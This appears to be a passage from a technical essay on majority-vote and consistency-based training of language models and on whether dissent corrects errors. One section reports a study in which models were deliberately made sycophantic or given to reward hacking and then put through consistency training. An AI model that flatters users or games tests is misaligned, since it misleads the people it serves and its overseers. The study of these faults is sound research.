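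1. Train two networks in the usual way.
2. Train a third, the devil's advocate, on random labels that are always different from the recorded one. Draw new false labels on every pass through the data.
3. Freeze the devil's advocate and add its scores to those of each ordinary network. Train the ordinary networks to give the recorded label despite this interference, and to stay close to each other's scores.
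4. To classify a new text, add the two ordinary networks' scores and subtract the devil's advocate's.

The table compares this with averaging the scores of three or four ordinary networks. Each figure is the average accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Classes | Three ordinary networks | Two and a devil's advocate | Four ordinary networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBpedia | 14 | 98.83% | 98.84% | 98.90% |
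| Yahoo Answers | 17 | 75.33% | 76.26% | 76.37% |
| Yelp | 5 | 64.60% | 64.58% | 65.07% |
| AG News | 4 | 92.44% | 92.71% | 92.68% |
| IMDB | 2 | 90.84% | 90.88% | 90.66% |

The devil's advocate clearly helped on Yahoo Answers and AG News and made almost no difference elsewhere. A fourth ordinary network did about as well. The largest gain, from 71.7% to 78.9% accuracy, came with a different design, a small transformer that had overfitted the Yahoo data.

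Human dissenters can be right, but the devil's advocate model learns to give any answer except the recorded one. It therefore gives the recorded answer its lowest score, and when the ensemble subtracts its scores, the effect is another vote for that answer. On IMDB, which has only two classes, the devil's advocate is an ordinary classifier with its output reversed. If the recorded labels share an error, the ensemble will reinforce it.

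### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A majority can also come from one model's own samples. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. This risks the loop described earlier, in which a common wrong answer becomes more likely with every round.

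Even so, the method often works. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that it raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Coin-flip rewards also produced large gains with that model on that test, so the model may have learned less than the increase suggests. But Wilson and colleagues found a more general reason for the method to work.

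Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on batches of 256 maths problems and calculated how each update would have differed if it had used the true answers instead of the majority answers. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own solutions caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch caused the rest. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch, but the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

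So wrong majorities do serious damage only if they push the model in a common direction. In a very large batch, the part of the update that points the wrong way shrinks to

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

times the size of the correct update. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its correct update, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors, or the correct updates, align across problems. With 30% wrong majorities and equal sizes, the misdirected part is 30% as large as the correct update if errors are as closely aligned as correct updates, but only 4% if they are one-fiftieth as aligned. In the Qwen3-4B run, errors were initially 30 to 60 times less aligned than correct updates, about the same as with random rewards.

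Wilson and colleagues found the same difference between scattered and consistent errors when they corrupted the rewards. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update intact. Flipping the same share by a rule, which took rewards from the longest correct solutions and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones, changed the update's direction.

A wrong majority also does less harm than one might expect because some wrong answers still go unrewarded. Suppose four of ten answers give the same wrong number, three are right and three are wrong in other ways. Majority voting assigns the wrong reward to the first seven but correctly gives none to the last three. *CoRE* (2026) notes that this preserves part of the training signal.

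In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training on true answers still gave better final results than majority voting. They also expect voting to fail where models share a misconception, or where training returns to the same problems until errors add up. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majorities are wrong much more often on harder problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on problems from AIME 2025, and its majority answers were almost always wrong. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

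### How a right answer disappears

A correct minority answer has little time to overtake a wrong majority. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions. Each question eventually locked into one answer, which they defined as that answer reaching a probability of 95%. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in questions switched to another answer.

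They derived a formula for the outcome when two answers start out close together and well ahead of the others. In its simplest form, which assumes that training on one answer leaves the others' scores alone, the probability that the runner-up wins is

$$P\left(Z > \frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, $\eta$ is the size of each training step and $\bar\sigma$ measures the random variation in the votes. In one of their simulations the runner-up won 30% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, the formula would give it about 15%, because smaller steps average out more of the luck in early votes. Answers in third place or lower almost never win when the steps are small.

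In a real network, answers share parameters, so a leading answer can decline because it resembles one that is declining. Hwang and colleagues accounted for this in predictions they made before training began, and these matched the outcomes better than a simpler statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The theory does not depend on which answer is right. A correct answer survives if it starts close to the lead and has some luck, or if the shared parameters happen to favour it.

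*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the extinction window as the period in which the correct answer survives only as a minority. According to Hwang and colleagues, a wrong majority is nearly irreversible once the window closes, so a method meant to recover the correct answer has to intervene before then.

### CoDA

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a method called CoDA that uses both majority and minority answers. For each maths problem, the model writes ten solutions. If at least two reach the same answer, the method picks one solution with the most common answer and gives it to a frozen copy of the original model, which acts as a teacher. The model being trained then writes a new solution without seeing the chosen one, and learns to match the teacher's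 probabilities for each token.

A second term in the loss uses disagreement. It takes at most one minority solution per problem and adds a penalty for each of its tokens,

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\beta\ell}\right)-\ln 2$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the token's current probability divided by its original one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive if it has risen.

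The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Uses correct answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 29.74% | 51.97% |
| Majority-vote rewards | no | 31.42% | 52.73% |
| CoDA, consensus only | no | 34.37% | 53.70% |
| CoDA with the disagreement term | no | 36.12% | 54.57% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | yes | 32.69% | 54.40% |

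The disagreement term suppresses minority answers and does nothing to preserve them. Guo and colleagues present it as a way to stop these answers from rising above their original probability, but it keeps pushing a token's probability down even after it has fallen below its starting value. The push is still more than half as strong when the token is 20,000 times less likely than it was at the start. The term suppresses correct minority solutions in the same way as wrong ones, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge and the reason they give it a small weight. It most likely helps because most minority answers are wrong.

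The size of the gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper lists the smaller consensus-only model's average as 35.28% instead of 34.37%, which would reduce the improvement from 1.75 points to 0.84. The five scores behind the 35.28% average also appear in another table for a model trained on the longest majority solutions, so one set may be a copying error. Showing the teacher the shortest majority solution instead of a random one changed the average by 0.86 points, about as much as the smaller improvement. The paper gives no margins of error, and three of the five test sets are single years of AIME, with 30 problems each.

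The evidence that dissent stabilises training comes from one test set, HMMT 2025. With consensus-only training, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply late in training. With the disagreement term, it fell more gradually, and it stayed stable when the researchers used the answer key to remove every problem with a wrong majority. But in the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, the consensus-only version scored higher on HMMT 2025 (46.04%) than the version with the disagreement term (44.58%). Removing the wrong majorities also raised the average over all five test sets only slightly, from 53.70% to 53.90%. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong majorities often do little harm overall.

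### Promoting a minority answer

Other methods are designed to recover correct minority answers. CoRE gives more weight to groups of solutions that are coherent and confident, even if the groups are small. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, it improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for ordinary majority voting. Removing either the measure of confidence or the comparison between solutions nearly eliminated this advantage.

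*Dual Consensus* (2026) uses a second copy of the model that has unlearned the dominant answer. If an answer has probability $p_0$ in the original model and $p_1$ in the copy, its score is

$$\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

A wrong answer whose share of the votes falls from 50% to 5% after unlearning scores 0.09, so it loses to a right answer that rises from 30% to 40% and scores 0.34. The proof that this method beats majority voting assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer and spares the right one. If a correct majority answer were just as easy to suppress, the same calculation would replace it with a wrong one. Simply pooling the votes of both models scored 64.7 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 78.7 for the original model alone.

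A more dependable approach is to get evidence from outside the model. The tool-verification method checks solutions with an external tool and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. A lone correct solution can then beat a popular wrong one because the tool verified it. This is easiest in subjects such as maths and programming, where a tool can check the work.

### Consistency can reinforce bad behaviour

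Many developers train models to give similar answers when asked a question repeatedly or in different ways. Africa and Mani (2026) tested how this consistency training affects models that already behave badly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For example, one kind keeps the most confident of three answers, and another keeps an answer only if it stays the same in a different format.

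Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, fell in 63%. Reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews was as likely to rise as to fall. But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, fell in only 25% of runs. A sycophantic model might agree with a user who says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

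Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how uniform each behaviour is. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while the models cheated on tests in many different ways. Selecting answers that agree with one another therefore favours the sycophantic ones, much as a vote favours a mistake that everyone shares.

Much of the improvement on the other faults had little to do with consistency. Fine-tuning models on one unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs but barely changed sycophancy. Having a model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points on average.

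The effect on sycophancy was almost 20 points in base Llama models but close to zero in instruction-tuned versions. The researchers also induced every fault on purpose, and none of the seven methods was a simple majority vote. The study is good evidence that agreement can reinforce a stable fault, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Documents that contradict the majority

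By default, pretraining weights a dissenting claim by its share of the data rather than discarding it in favor of the majority claim. Dissenting documents can correct a false majority only if the model uses the reasons they give or detects that the dissenting claim fits better with the rest of the corpus.

Existing experiments with contradictory documents can't show whether dissent corrects a majority that is wrong. Pham and colleagues used contradictory biographies of fictional people, as did Li, Cao and colleagues. Neither version of a fictional life is true, so neither study could test whether dissent moved the model towards the truth. None of the experiments described here adds contrarian documents to a corpus and measures whether the model becomes better at rejecting a consensus error.

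There is a theoretical reason to expect that an inconsistent corpus could teach a model to pay more attention to new information. Imagine that every document about a battle gives its year twice. If all the documents agree, a model that has memorised the year can predict the second mention perfectly without looking at the first. If 10% of the documents give a different year, a model that relies on memory has an average loss of

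$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

on the second mention, while a model that looks back at the first can reduce the loss to zero. Inconsistency therefore rewards reading the document.

But this lesson only teaches a model to follow whatever the current document says. A model that learned it would accept a false correction in a prompt as readily as a true one. To weigh evidence, the model must also learn which documents to believe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn this from cues about a source, although a source that repeats a popular falsehood can look reliable too.

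### Diversity across models

Some researchers worry about *knowledge collapse*, in which the ideas people encounter shrink to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set as models learn from one another's output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows this.

The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

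A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. A group of four did best on average over the ten rounds. When the models had 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round reduced the damage, especially for the single model, but diversity still helped.

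Part of the benefit may come from training each of 16 models on only a sixteenth of the text, which helps once the text has become harmful to learn from. Hodel and West include this in their explanation, though their further tests suggest it can't explain the whole effect. The models also differed only because they were trained on different random pieces of the same collection, so their differences didn't amount to dissent. And the experiment measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence about whether they can correct a false belief.

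Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims that existing models make. They asked 27 models about 155 topics with 200 different prompts, split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. Two equally common claims give a diversity of 2, and a 70/30 split gives 1.84.

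Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, but the top pages from a Google search reached at least 3,110. Models that could use search results gave more varied answers than those relying on memory. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorise more.

This measure counts false claims as much as true ones. Some of the extra variety in small models could therefore be mistakes, and a model that stopped repeating several different errors would appear less diverse. Wright and colleagues say that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy.

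Keeping minority views in the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will express them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared model-written book reviews with human ones from Goodreads. Some models covered most of the topics human reviewers raised, but rarer perspectives still appeared less often than in the human reviews. Higher temperatures and prompts describing different reviewers did not close the gap.

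### An experiment with dissenting documents

Researchers could directly test whether dissenting documents help by inventing diseases and training a model from scratch on text about them. Most documents would state a cause for each disease, and this prevailing claim would be right for only half of the diseases. Other documents would be patient records from which a careful reader could work out the true cause.

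The corpus would come in three versions of equal length. The first would contain no dissent. In the second, 5% of the documents that name a cause would assert a different cause from the majority's without giving a reason. In the third, those documents would also cite patient records as evidence. Dissent would be equally common whether the majority was right or wrong, so a model could gain nothing by always choosing the minority's answer. When the majority was right, the dissenters would have to quote the records selectively, as real contrarians often do.

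The first test would measure the probability that the model gives to the true cause. If the model only counts documents, both kinds of dissent should move about 5% of the probability to the minority claim, whether that claim is true or false. If the model can use the evidence, dissent with reasons should raise the probability of the true cause much more where the majority is wrong than it lowers it where the majority is right.

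A second test would use diseases for which the corpus contained no dissent. The researchers would put new patient records in the prompt, some of which contradict the prevailing claim and some of which only seem to. If a model had learned to weigh evidence by training on dissent about other diseases, it should change its answer more often than a model trained without dissent when the records really contradict the claim, but no more often when they only seem to. If it changed its answer more often in both cases, the dissenting documents would only have made it easier to persuade.
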